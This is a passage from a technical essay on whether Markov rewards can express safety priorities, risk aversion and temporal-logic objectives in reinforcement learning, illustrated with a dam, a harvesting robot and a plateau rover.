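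Together with independence, this axiom determines every comparison of risks. Suppose one plan has a 2% chance of failure and another a 1% chance. Independence lets us remove the 1% chance of failure they share. This leaves a plan with some risk and a plan with none, and by Safety First, the plan with none is better. If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, utility needs only two entries. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility), and the catastrophe gets (−1, 0). A plan with a 1% chance of failure and a utility of 10 otherwise gets (−0.01, 9.9).

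Adding memorylessness, the axiom that the past doesn't affect how two futures compare, gives a rule for building these pairs step by step. Let e be an ordinary step and τ what follows it:

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the chance that the rest of the run is safe. Today's power counts only if the dam never fails, because all runs that end in failure are equally bad, however much power they produced first. Suppose today's power is worth 3, the future has the pair (−0.01, 10), and the discount is 0.9. The pair for the whole run is then (−0.01, 0.99 × 3 + 0.9 × 10), which equals (−0.01, 11.97).

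The first entry has no discount, for the same reason. A run that ends in failure has a first entry of −1 whether the dam fails today or in a century, so adding a day to the start of the run must leave the −1 unchanged. A council that would give up something to postpone an unavoidable failure doesn't have this preference.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also proves that, even without continuity, every finite environment has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. A planner can find one by computing the best achievable value of the first entry and deleting every action that falls short of it. The remaining policies all tie on the first entry, so ordinary planning can choose among them on the second. If three gate settings carry long-run risks of 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2% and generate 5, 8 and 20 units of power, the planner deletes the third setting and chooses the second.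 Constrained problems such as the quarry's can require a randomized policy, or one that depends on where the agent is likely to start, and the paper attributes this difference to their violation of independence.

The proof assumes that every entry has a discount below 1, but the first entry in the safety rule does not. The conclusion still holds for catastrophes. Let v be the lowest achievable chance of ever reaching the catastrophe from the current state, and suppose the program always takes an action that doesn't raise v on average. Since v is 1 once the dam has failed, the chance of failure can't exceed the starting value of v. Deleting the inferior actions is therefore safe, and the second stage is an ordinary discounted problem.

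### A very large penalty

No finite penalty for catastrophe puts safety above everything, although an enormous penalty is the usual suggestion. Suppose failure carries a penalty of 1,000,000 and the council can gain 1 unit of power by accepting an extra risk p. The expected penalty is 1,000,000p, so the program accepts the risk whenever p is below one in a million. A penalty of a trillion lowers that threshold to one in a trillion.

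In a fixed, finite environment, however, the threshold may never matter. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their risks. Once the penalty exceeds the range of benefits divided by this difference, no benefit can make up for the extra risk. In the following example, the benefits range over 90 units and the smallest difference in risk is 0.002, so any penalty above 45,000 is enough.

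| Policy | Chance of failure | Power if failure costs nothing extra | Return with a penalty of 10,000 | Return with a penalty of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reservoir, turbines on | 0.001 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Low reservoir, turbines mostly off | 0.001 | 10 | 0 | −40 |
| High reservoir | 0.003 | 100 | 70 | −50 |

With the larger penalty, the program keeps the reservoir low and the turbines on, as the council wants. At least one deterministic policy is always optimal under a Markov reward, so no random policy can do better.

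*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for a sufficient penalty in problems where every run eventually ends. It multiplies the range of the rewards per step by the longest expected length of a run, then divides by the smallest nonzero difference in risk between policies. If rewards differ by at most 1, runs last at most 100 steps on average and the smallest nonzero difference in risk is 0.001, a penalty above 100,000 suffices. The paper presents the method as consistent with the reward hypothesis because it needs only a better reward and no second signal.

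Computing this penalty exactly requires the risk of every policy, which is impractical in a large environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent estimate a penalty from the highest and lowest values it has encountered while learning. They also tested fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Agents with small penalties ended up in the lava more often, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. Choosing an enormous penalty can therefore slow learning even when it makes the right policy optimal.

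Discounting makes the required penalty larger still. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers mistakes that lead inevitably to an unsafe state some steps later, after which the agent receives a penalty at every step forever. Suppose ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9. A penalty of about 1.9 per step is enough to deter the mistake if the unsafe state is 10 steps away, but the penalty has to be nearly 38,000 if that state is 100 steps away.

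The same device is useful in optimization more generally. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a problem's data to compute a weight that gives a single weighted objective exactly the same best solutions as a lexicographic one. But no single penalty works for every dam. For any penalty M, there could be another dam where a higher reservoir gains 1 unit of power and adds a risk of 1/(2M), and the program would accept that risk.

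No penalty reproduces the council's full ranking either, even at the first dam. Consider a program that tosses a weighted coin once, choosing the high reservoir with probability 1% and otherwise the low reservoir with the turbines on. Its risk is 0.00102 and its expected power is 40.6. The council ranks it below the policy with the turbines mostly off, which has a risk of 0.001. But with the penalty of 50,000, the program's return is −10.4, while the policy with the turbines mostly off gets −40. A larger penalty can correct this comparison, but the same mistake recurs if the probability of choosing the high reservoir is small enough. This is an instance of Skalse and Abate's result that a Markov reward can't rank all policies lexicographically, except in degenerate cases.

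The large penalty is therefore good enough if the designer only needs the right policy to be optimal in a known environment. It fails if the designer has to write one reward for environments that nobody has seen yet, or needs the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. The council's ranking is also open to doubt. Many people would accept an extra risk of 1 in 50,000 to get four times as much power, and so would rank the policies as the reward does.

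### Infinite and infinitesimal rewards

If enough reward can always outweigh a finite penalty, another option is to use a different number system for rewards. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He relies on the Archimedean property of the real numbers. However small a positive number is, adding it to itself enough times gives a sum larger than any given number.

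Suppose a robotic surgeon can make an endless series of possible errors, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. Let "significantly worse" mean that the reward is lower by at least some fixed amount r. The rewards for the errors then fall by at least r each time, so they eventually drop below the reward for killing the patient, whatever number that is. No real-valued reward can therefore fit all these judgements. Alexander admits that a reader may doubt whether surgical errors have this structure, so he also gives the example of an endless series of mathematical theories, each of which proves the consistency of the one before, and another theory stronger than all of them.

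Alexander also argues that a large finite reward is not an adequate substitute for an infinite one. In his example, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th press, and so on, and nothing on the others. An agent that values infinite rewards should keep pressing blue. If the designer replaces infinity with 1,000,000, blue is better at first. But after press number 1,048,576, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, so blue gives less than 1 per press and the agent switches to red. The designer could avoid this by doubling the reward each time, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the right behaviour into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

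The button example shows well why no single finite number can stand in for infinity in every environment. The wider conclusion about AGI is less convincing. The surgeon's difficulty comes from the fixed amount r. Penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the errors, and 2 for killing the patient, keep everything in the right order, but the penalties for later errors become almost equal. That matters for choices under risk, but it needn't stop an agent from understanding the task. Alexander requires only that an AGI could understand and attempt such tasks, and an agent might learn to do so by training on real-valued rewards for other tasks.

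As remedies, Alexander suggests training from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards, or using a number system that includes infinities. The simplest such system he considers is the formal Laurent series, which are sums of powers of an infinitesimal ε. Here ε⁻¹ is larger than every real number, and the larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power of ε where they differ. The council's utility would be −(chance of failure) × ε⁻¹ + power. With two priorities, this is the same comparison as Hausner's list in different notation.

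Alexander thinks Laurent series are too limited for a general agent, because the strength of mathematical theories has a more deeply nested structure than they do. The hyperreal numbers are richer but depend on a mathematical object that provably exists but that nobody can explicitly construct. He considers the surreal numbers the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical, because a program would need elaborate symbolic machinery to calculate with them.

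### When every action carries some risk

The council may not want the strict priority it asked for. Almost no two gate settings carry exactly the same risk of failure, so the program would hardly ever compare how much power they generate. It would drain the reservoir and keep it empty if that lowered the risk by one in a trillion. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

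Moral philosophers face the same problem with absolute prohibitions, such as "never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefits". *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) distinguishes three ways of applying such a rule when an action only risks breaking it.

- *Forbid any risk.* Since almost every action has some chance of breaking almost any rule, this forbids nearly everything. A court could never convict anyone.
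- *Forbid only certain violations.* Since almost nothing is certain, the rule would hardly ever apply.
- *Forbid risks above a threshold.* This seems sensible for single actions but leads to contradictions when actions are combined.

The standard illustration of the trouble with thresholds comes from Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots him. The moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never someone who is a threat by accident. Suppose each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent, and shooting is forbidden if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10%. Shooting either skier is then permissible, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 −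 0.94², or 11.6%. Judging each shot separately doesn't help much because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, it would permit killing both skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them with one.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), that the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces rather than to the total. Each skier has a 6% chance of being wronged, so shooting both is permissible. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by launching a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier has to launch the missile, because it exposes no individual to a risk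 above 10%.

Some philosophers keep the lexical priority but ignore very small risks. Smith notes that many people would happily drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, although the trip might kill someone. He credits Lee-Stronach with combining lists of utilities with negligible risks. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) argues that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. But ignoring small risks could make the theory unstable, because many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. Smith's solution is to decide which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is.

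Huemer would rather give up absolute priority and let every reason have a finite weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to do this that keeps much of the original rule. Suppose the value of saving lives rises with the number saved but never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. This utility is a single number and satisfies continuity.

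A discounted Markov reward can do the same for the dam, because discounting already limits the total benefit. If a day's power is worth at most 1 and γ = 0.999, all future power is worth at most 1,000. With a penalty of 10,000, no amount of power can justify certain and immediate failure. Power can justify an immediate failure risk of at most about 9%, and a larger penalty would lower that limit. The weakness is that discounting also shrinks the penalty for later failures, so a failure 26 years from now would count for less than one day's power today.

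"Safety above everything" can mean that no benefit would justify a catastrophe that is sure to happen, and a scalar reward can represent that preference. It can also mean that no benefit would justify any increase in the probability of catastrophe, however small. A scalar reward can't represent this second preference, but few people who drive cars or live below dams act on it.

### Slack in learning algorithms

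Engineers have nevertheless built agents with strict priorities. In a common design, the agent learns a separate estimate of expected return for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions that score best on the first objective and chooses among them using the second. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies this to rules of conduct. Its agent first minimizes the expected number of violations, then its non-compliance with rules that other considerations have overridden, and only then maximizes reward. *LexiSafe* (2026) similarly trains agents entirely from recorded data, for safety first and performance second.

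Exact ties are even rarer among learned estimates than among true values. If two gate settings both have a true risk of 0.1%, the program might estimate them at 0.100% and 0.101%, and this error alone would decide the choice. Many algorithms therefore allow some slack, keeping every action within a small margin of the best. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* cites a 2015 planning method by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib whose proof of convergence relies on such slack. It also cites 2022 work by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, who gave two families of lexicographic learning algorithms, proved that they converge and tested them on benchmarks.

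Slack lets the second objective matter again, but it reintroduces the problem with thresholds. Suppose the program may accept an extra risk of failure of up to 1 in 10,000 each day. Over ten years, this can add up to a 31% chance of failure. If the first objective is discounted, the total loss is at most the slack per step divided by 1 − γ, so a designer can choose the slack to keep the total loss within a chosen limit. Without a discount, as in the safety rule above, there is no such bound over an endless run.

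An agent with slack may also have no consistent ranking of its options. Suppose settings A, B and C add daily risks of 0, 0.9 and 1.8 in 10,000, each generates more power than the one before, and the slack is 1 in 10,000. When all three are available, the program rules out C because its risk exceeds A's by more than the slack, and chooses B. If A becomes unavailable, C's risk is within the slack of B's, so the program chooses C. Its choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though it never chooses A. Neither a reward nor a true lexicographic preference produces this behavior.

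*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses a fixed standard instead. In a small simulated world, a network earns reward for its own task while people sometimes ask it for water. A separate learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1 according to the worst harm that could follow if the network made the best choices afterwards. The network may take only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those with the highest score. It chooses among these according to its own reward. Suppose the water is poisoned and there are two steps left to serve someone. Handing over the water scores 0. Continuing with the task scores 0.2, because it leaves no time to help safely. Replacing the water scores 1, so the network must do that.

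Balogh proves that this veto works however large the network's own rewards become, whereas a fixed penalty can work only if those rewards are bounded. In tests in this world and a similar one about speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the score depends on the worst possible outcome, not on its probability. At a dam where every gate setting could conceivably lead to failure, all the settings would score 0 and tie for the highest score, so the program could choose whichever generated the most power.

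## Preferring a sure thing: caution about risk over a whole run

Many people would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate use this preference to ask whether a Markov reward can make an agent cautious. Suppose a harvesting robot spends each day either in a greenhouse, which always yields 5 crates of tomatoes, or in an open field, which yields 11 crates, or none if there is frost. Frost comes half the time, and the farmer wants the robot to be cautious.

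A reward function can easily express this caution for a single day. If 11 crates earn a reward of 8 instead of 11, the field is worth 4 on average and the greenhouse 5. Economists model caution this way, using a concave utility function, in which each extra crate adds less than the one before. Such a preference obeys all four vNM axioms.

The farmer cares about the season's total harvest. The designer could still reshape each day's reward, for example by paying the square root of the day's harvest, but this makes the robot cautious about every day separately. Over 100 days, the field yields 550 crates on average and beats the greenhouse's 500 about 82% of the time. A farmer whose utility is the square root of the season's total would choose the field every day over the greenhouse every day, but the robot would always choose the greenhouse. The reshaped reward also ranks some outcomes wrongly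 even when no risk is involved. A good field day followed by a frost yields 11 crates and two greenhouse days yield 10, but the reshaped reward gives the second a higher score, 4.5 against 3.3.

### Why new step rewards don't help

No other daily rewards do better, as long as they rank seasons by their total harvest. Let r₀, r₅ and r₁₁ be the rewards for days that yield 0, 5 and 11 crates, with no discount. Eleven greenhouse days yield 55 crates, and so do five good field days and six frosts. These seasons must tie, so

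11r₅ = 5r₁₁ + 6r₀

The average reward for a field day, (r₀ + r₁₁)/2, is therefore higher than r₅ by (r₁₁ − r₀)/22, so the field is the better choice on average under any such reward.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discounted returns. Suppose two Markov rewards use the same fixed discount γ ≥ 0.5, and their returns G₁ and G₂ rank all trajectories alike. Then G₁ is a positive affine transformation of G₂ (G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0), so both rewards also rank all gambles alike. The designer's ranking of guaranteed runs therefore fixes the attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard cautious utilities (exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic functions of the return) is itself the return of a Markov reward.

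The proof uses the same kind of tie. With γ = 0.5, the first day carries half of the total weight, the second a quarter, and so on. An endless run of good field days and frosts ties with an endless run of greenhouse days if the good days carry 5/11 of the weight. In binary, 5/11 is 0.0111010001 repeating, so the good days must fall on days 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 of every ten. For any γ from 0.5 up to 1, every share of the weight corresponds to some choice of days, but below 0.5 some shares do not.

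Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but it does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1 and rewards of at most 11, everything after today is worth at most 1.22, so the better of two runs is the one with the higher reward on the first day they differ. Daily rewards of 0, 5 and 11 then rank all runs in the same order as rewards of 0, 8 and 11, but the field is the better choice under the first set and the greenhouse under the second. The need for a lower limit hardly restricts the theorem in practice, because designers typically choose a γ of at least 0.9.

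### What the robot has gained so far

Skalse and Abate explain the result by pointing out that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on earlier gains. This happens to the farmer whose utility is the square root of the total, on the last day of the season. If the barn is empty, the greenhouse gives a utility of 2.24 and the field gives 1.66 on average. If the barn already holds 100 crates, the greenhouse gives 10.25 and the field gives 10.27 on average. The field becomes the better choice at 11 crates. Under a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so a robot whose state leaves out the barn's contents can't be relied on to switch.

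The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception when only possible runs are considered. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the whole past, and the designer can reshape the return in any way. The delivery robot's environment isn't a tree, but its two canal penalties also ranked all possible runs the same way while implying different preferences about risk.

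Skalse and Abate give little weight to the exception because the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to use it, and the resulting reward may produce different behaviour elsewhere. This objection is weaker if the designer adds only the barn's contents to the state. A reward of √(c + r) − √c each time the barn goes from c crates to c + r adds up to the square root of the total, whatever the weather or the farm's layout.

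### Caution that needs no memory

One kind of caution doesn't depend on past gains at all. Let G be the undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, and let

U = 1 − exp(−αG)

where a larger α > 0 means more caution. If a run begins with a step t that earns r and continues with the history h, then

U(t·h) = 1 − exp(−αr) exp(−αG(h)) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr) U(h)

This is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues. The step's reward is 1 − exp(−αr) and its discount is exp(−αr), which is between 0 and 1 because r isn't negative. The table gives the values for α = 0.1.

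| Day's harvest | Reward | Discount on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 crates | 0 | 1 |
| 5 crates | 0.393 | 0.607 |
| 11 crates | 0.667 | 0.333 |

A greenhouse day now earns 0.393 and a field day 0.333 on average. A day without a harvest doesn't reduce the value of the future, so the discount doesn't reflect impatience. Suppose each crate has a 9.5% chance of containing a winning ticket and the farmer needs only one. U is then the probability of finding a ticket, and the discount is the probability that the day's crates didn't contain one, so that later crates still matter.

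Skalse and Abate list exponential utility among the functions that no Markov reward can express. Their result and this one are both correct, because they make different assumptions about the discount. Skalse and Abate require the original return and the new one to use the same fixed γ. Here the original total has no discount, and the new discount depends on the day's harvest. Eleven greenhouse days still tie with five good field days and six frosts, but the equation 11r₅ = 5r₁₁ + 6r₀ no longer follows, since each harvest shrinks the weight of later ones. Exponential caution about an undiscounted total therefore has a Markov reward in the sense of Bowling and colleagues, but not one with a fixed discount.

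If the original return is discounted, even a discount that varies by step isn't enough. The second factor in the derivation becomes exp(−αγG(h)), so caution falls from α to αγ after one step. The greenhouse is better than the field only if α is above about 0.033. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the robot should therefore work in the greenhouse for eleven days and in the field from then on. A reward can produce this only if the state includes the date.

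*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes Chung and Sobel's 1987 method for the discounted case. The method changes the utility function at each step, so the policy depends on time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead looks for the best policy that doesn't depend on time. Its literature review found no earlier algorithm that finds this policy using a separate estimate for each state. Most earlier methods adjusted a parameterized policy step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best one. On the farm, a policy that ignores the date can't make the switch on day twelve, so even the best such policy falls short of the farmer's optimum.

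Losses need a small extension because Bowling and colleagues cap the discount at 1. With α = 0.1, losing 5 crates would multiply the value of the future by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The formula in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* allows any positive multiplier, so it covers losses too.

Marthe and colleagues study which measures of an undiscounted total, over a fixed number of steps, dynamic programming can optimize exactly without extra memory. They prove that the only continuous ones are the mean and the exponential utilities, or measures equivalent to them. Any measure that dynamic programming can optimize this way must satisfy independence and a translation property, under which adding the same amount to every outcome of two gambles never reverses the preference between them. The farmer's square-root utility violates the translation property, because having 100 crates in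 the barn reverses the choice between greenhouse and field.

The translation property also means that exponential caution doesn't change with past gains. With α = 0.1, the robot chooses the greenhouse every day, however full the barn is and however long the season. With α below about 0.033, it chooses the field every day. Someone who would take more risks after a good month needs a different utility function and a state that records the gains.

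### Penalizing variance

Another common way to express caution is to subtract a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the example of a fund manager who cares about the mean and variance of the fund's return over a year and can rebalance during that year. The paper shows that policies that use the past or choose at random can do better than policies that do neither.

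Bowling and colleagues give a very small example. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the mean of the total reward minus λ times the variance of that total. The table shows five policies with λ = 3.

| Agent's choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of what chance paid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
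| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 after a 0, a coin toss after a 1 | 1 (75%) or 2 (25%) | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.6875 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| The same as chance paid | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Choosing the opposite of the random reward scores 1 for any λ, and always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ, so choosing the opposite is best when λ is above 2. An agent that can't remember the random reward can't follow this policy.

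Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and write that augmenting the state overcomes it. Augmentation does work for the best policy. If the state records the chance outcome, the designer can give a reward of 2 for choosing 1 after a 0, and −1 for choosing 1 after a 1. The four deterministic policies then have expected returns of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which rank them in the same order as their scores.

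No Markov reward can represent the full ranking, though, as the policy with the coin toss still shows. It mixes the two best policies, so its expected return under any Markov reward is halfway between theirs. But its score is lower than either of theirs, because the mixture adds uncertainty about the total. More memory can't change this, because the variance penalty violates independence as well. With λ = 3, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 reverses the preference, since the first mixture is an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the second is still a sure 0, which scores 0.

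Skalse and Abate's theorem on several objectives leads to the same conclusion. The variance is the mean of the squared total minus the square of the mean total. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* points out that the mean total and the mean squared total are both linear, so methods for several objectives can handle them together. If the state includes a running total, each is the expected return of a Markov reward. But the score also contains the square of the mean total, so it isn't a weighted sum of the two, and only weighted sums can be expressed as a single Markov reward.

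Few people probably want this ranking. The best agent turns down a free 1 because it has already received 1 by chance, like a farmer dumping crates after a good week. It would also turn down a free lottery ticket. Someone who wants a steady result can replace the variance with the squared distance from a fixed target. With a target of 1, choosing the opposite is again best, the coin toss falls halfway between the two policies it mixes, and the agent needs no memory beyond a running total in the state. Exponential utility, another substitute, ranks normally distributed totals by the mean minus α/2 times the variance, but it never makes throwing away a reward worthwhile.

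### Agents that keep a running total

Recent methods put the reward gathered so far into the state, often together with an estimate of the whole distribution of future returns. Marthe and colleagues prove that, for planning, learning the distribution without the running total doesn't extend the set of measures that dynamic programming can optimize exactly. Learning the distribution does help in judging the risk of a given policy. They also bound the error of such estimates when the program stores only a fixed number of points from each distribution, and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

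*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* combines the two. Its agent keeps track of a "stock", which is a starting value plus the rewards so far, rescaled at each step to allow for discounting. For each action, the agent estimates the distribution of the total future reward, adds the stock, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Changing the starting stock changes the agent's goal without retraining. For example, an agent that tries to bring its stock to zero will collect three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2.

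The paper also shows that, with a running total in the state, a reward can represent an objective only if the objective is an expected utility and scaling all returns by γ doesn't reverse its preferences. The variance penalty isn't an expected utility, and neither is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a widely used measure that averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. By this measure, a sure 0 is better than an even chance of −1 or 2, because the worst halves average 0 and −1. Mixing each equally with a sure 2 reverses the preference, because the worst halves then average 0 and 0.5.

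An agent can still find the policy with the best CVaR using a method Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011, which penalizes only the amount by which the total falls short of a threshold. This objective is an expected utility, so a reward can represent it once the state includes the running total. A search over thresholds then finds the right one. As with the variance penalty, adding memory lets a reward pick out the best policy but not reproduce the full ranking of policies.

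Dynamic programming on whole distributions of returns can optimize slightly more objectives than rewards can represent. For undiscounted runs of limited length, it can optimize the rule that every nonzero chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable. No reward can represent this rule, even if the state includes the stock.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid could walk to a safe reward of 1 or to a reward of 3 surrounded by squares that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent went to the safe reward when it was maximizing the average over a small share of its worst outcomes, and it chose the risky reward more often as that share grew. It sometimes earned nothing, which is a bad result for any attitude to risk. Errors in its estimates could make all actions look equally good, and it then moved at random.

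In a test on the video game Pong, researchers asked one agent to reach particular scores instead of the highest possible score. For targets between −4 and 2, its discounted score missed by less than 0.3 on average, but when the target was 4 it averaged only 2.26. The researchers shortened each game to 25 seconds because later points hardly affect a discounted total. They couldn't reproduce the results without also relabeling the agent's past experience with many different running totals. A running total adds only one number to the state, but the agent has to learn what to do at each value of that number, including values it seldom reaches during play.

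## Demands about all future time and about what stays possible

Most of the preferences so far depended on what had already happened, so keeping a record of the past often made them representable. Suppose a rover's operators instruct it never to leave a high plateau and always to be able to get back to base. No record of the past can show that the rover will never leave, because it could still leave later. Whether it could get back to base depends on routes it may never take.

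### Always, eventually, until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for instructions such as "never leave the plateau". It joins statements about single steps with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and adds four operators for time:

- *Next p*: p holds at the following step.
- *Always p*: p holds now and at every later step.
- *Eventually p*: p holds now or at some later step.
- *p until q*: q happens at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

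The operators can be nested. "Always eventually recharge" means that the rover will always recharge again, so it recharges infinitely often. The task with two doors can also be written as a formula, "always, if the robot opens one door, it shuts the next, and if it shuts one, it opens the next."

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite run, and a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. This score is an expected utility, where a run has utility 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the ranking of policies obeys all four vNM axioms. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* cites 2017 work by Littman and colleagues, who noted that many common tasks can be written in LTL, sometimes more easily than as Markov rewards.

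### A small chance at every step

Suppose the rover drives off the edge with probability ε at each step and can't climb back up. It is still on the plateau after n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows for any ε above 0. The formula "always on the plateau" therefore has a score of 1 if ε is 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. If the rover instead gets a reward of 1 for every step it starts on the plateau, with γ = 0.99, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − ε)).

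| Chance of leaving at each step | Chance of still being there after 1,000 steps | Chance of never leaving | Discounted return | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0 | 91.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0 | 50.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No other discounted Markov reward reproduces the logical ranking either. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 carries about 0.004% of the total weight, and a small enough ε makes leaving before then as unlikely as we like, so the return approaches its value at ε = 0 as ε shrinks. The logical ranking requires all policies with ε above 0 to tie. If they all have the same return, the limit is also that return, so the policy that never leaves ties with them too. A reward machine, an automaton that adds memory to a reward, has the same problem because its rewards are still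 discounted.

This kind of continuity differs from the vNM axiom of the same name, which concerns a single gamble between whole plans. A rover that tosses one coin at the start, then either stays forever or drives off, gets a logical score of 0.5, as the axiom requires. The score jumps from 1 to 0 when the rover has a small chance of driving off at every step, because the chance is repeated forever.

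The obstacle is the discount. With a penalty of 1 for leaving and no discount, the expected return is minus the probability of ever leaving, which ranks policies exactly as the formula does. The impossibility proof requires a discount below 1, while Bowling and colleagues allow a discount of 1. But they compare endless runs at every horizon from some point on, and this rule doesn't reproduce the formula's ties. At every horizon, a rover with ε = 0.001 is less likely to have left than one with ε = 0.01, so it ranks higher.

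The operators would probably agree with that, since the first rover lasts 1,000 steps on average and the second only 100. The logical ranking is also useless if some danger is unavoidable. If a gust of wind has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of blowing any rover off the plateau, every policy scores 0.

Discounting can nevertheless rank the wrong policy first, not just misorder the others. Suppose one route keeps the rover on the plateau for exactly 300 steps and then sends it over the edge. Another has a 10% chance of sending it over immediately but otherwise keeps it there forever. With a reward of 1 per step on the plateau and γ = 0.99, the first route has a value of 95.1 and the second 90. Raising γ to 0.999 gives the second route the higher value, but the first would come out ahead again if it lasted 10,000 steps before the fall.

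### Turning formulas into rewards

The usual way to train an agent on a formula is to build an automaton that tracks which parts of the formula the run has satisfied, and to attach rewards to the automaton. Skalse and Abate cite work from 2020 and 2021 that uses such automata for endless tasks, with one agent or several. For "never leave", the automaton only has to record whether the rover has left.

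"Always eventually recharge" is harder, because you can't tell from any finite part of a run whether it holds. One solution is to give a reward of 1 − ζ for each recharge, where ζ is slightly below 1, and discount everything after that step by ζ. Other steps have no reward and no discount. A run with k recharges is then worth 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many is worth 1. Bowling and colleagues allow this kind of Markov reward, in which the discount depends on the step.

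Suppose the rover can use a charger that will work ten times and then break for good, or attempt a crossing that has a 5% chance of reaching a permanent charger and otherwise leaves it without one. Under the formula, the crossing is better, by 0.05 to 0. Under the reward with ζ = 0.99, the failing charger is better, by 0.096 to 0.05. With ζ = 0.999, the failing charger is worth only 0.010, so the rover attempts the crossing.

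In any one finite environment, some ζ close enough to 1 makes the right policy optimal. But no single value is enough for every environment. For example, ζ = 0.999 would fail with a charger that works 1,000 times. The large penalty for a dam failure had the same limitation.

Learning is a separate problem, because the rover doesn't know the probabilities in advance. Suppose it has to choose between two tracks to patrol forever. One is safe, and on the other each lap has a one-in-100-million chance of a rockfall that carries the rover off the plateau. Even after a million trial laps on each, there is a 99% chance that it has seen no rockfall and can only guess which track is safe. If it guesses wrong, its chance of never leaving falls from 1 to 0. For any number of trials fixed in advance, rockfalls on some plateau could be too rare to show up, so no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal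 policy for "never leave" on every such plateau after that many trials.

Under the discounted reward with γ = 0.99, treating each lap as one step, the same wrong guess lowers the score by about 0.0001 out of 100. A deadline also helps. If the task is to stay on the plateau for 1,000 laps, the mistake lowers the chance of success by only 0.001 percentage points. Discounting prevents a reward from expressing the endless demand, but it also means that mistakes about very rare events barely affect the score.

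### Average reward

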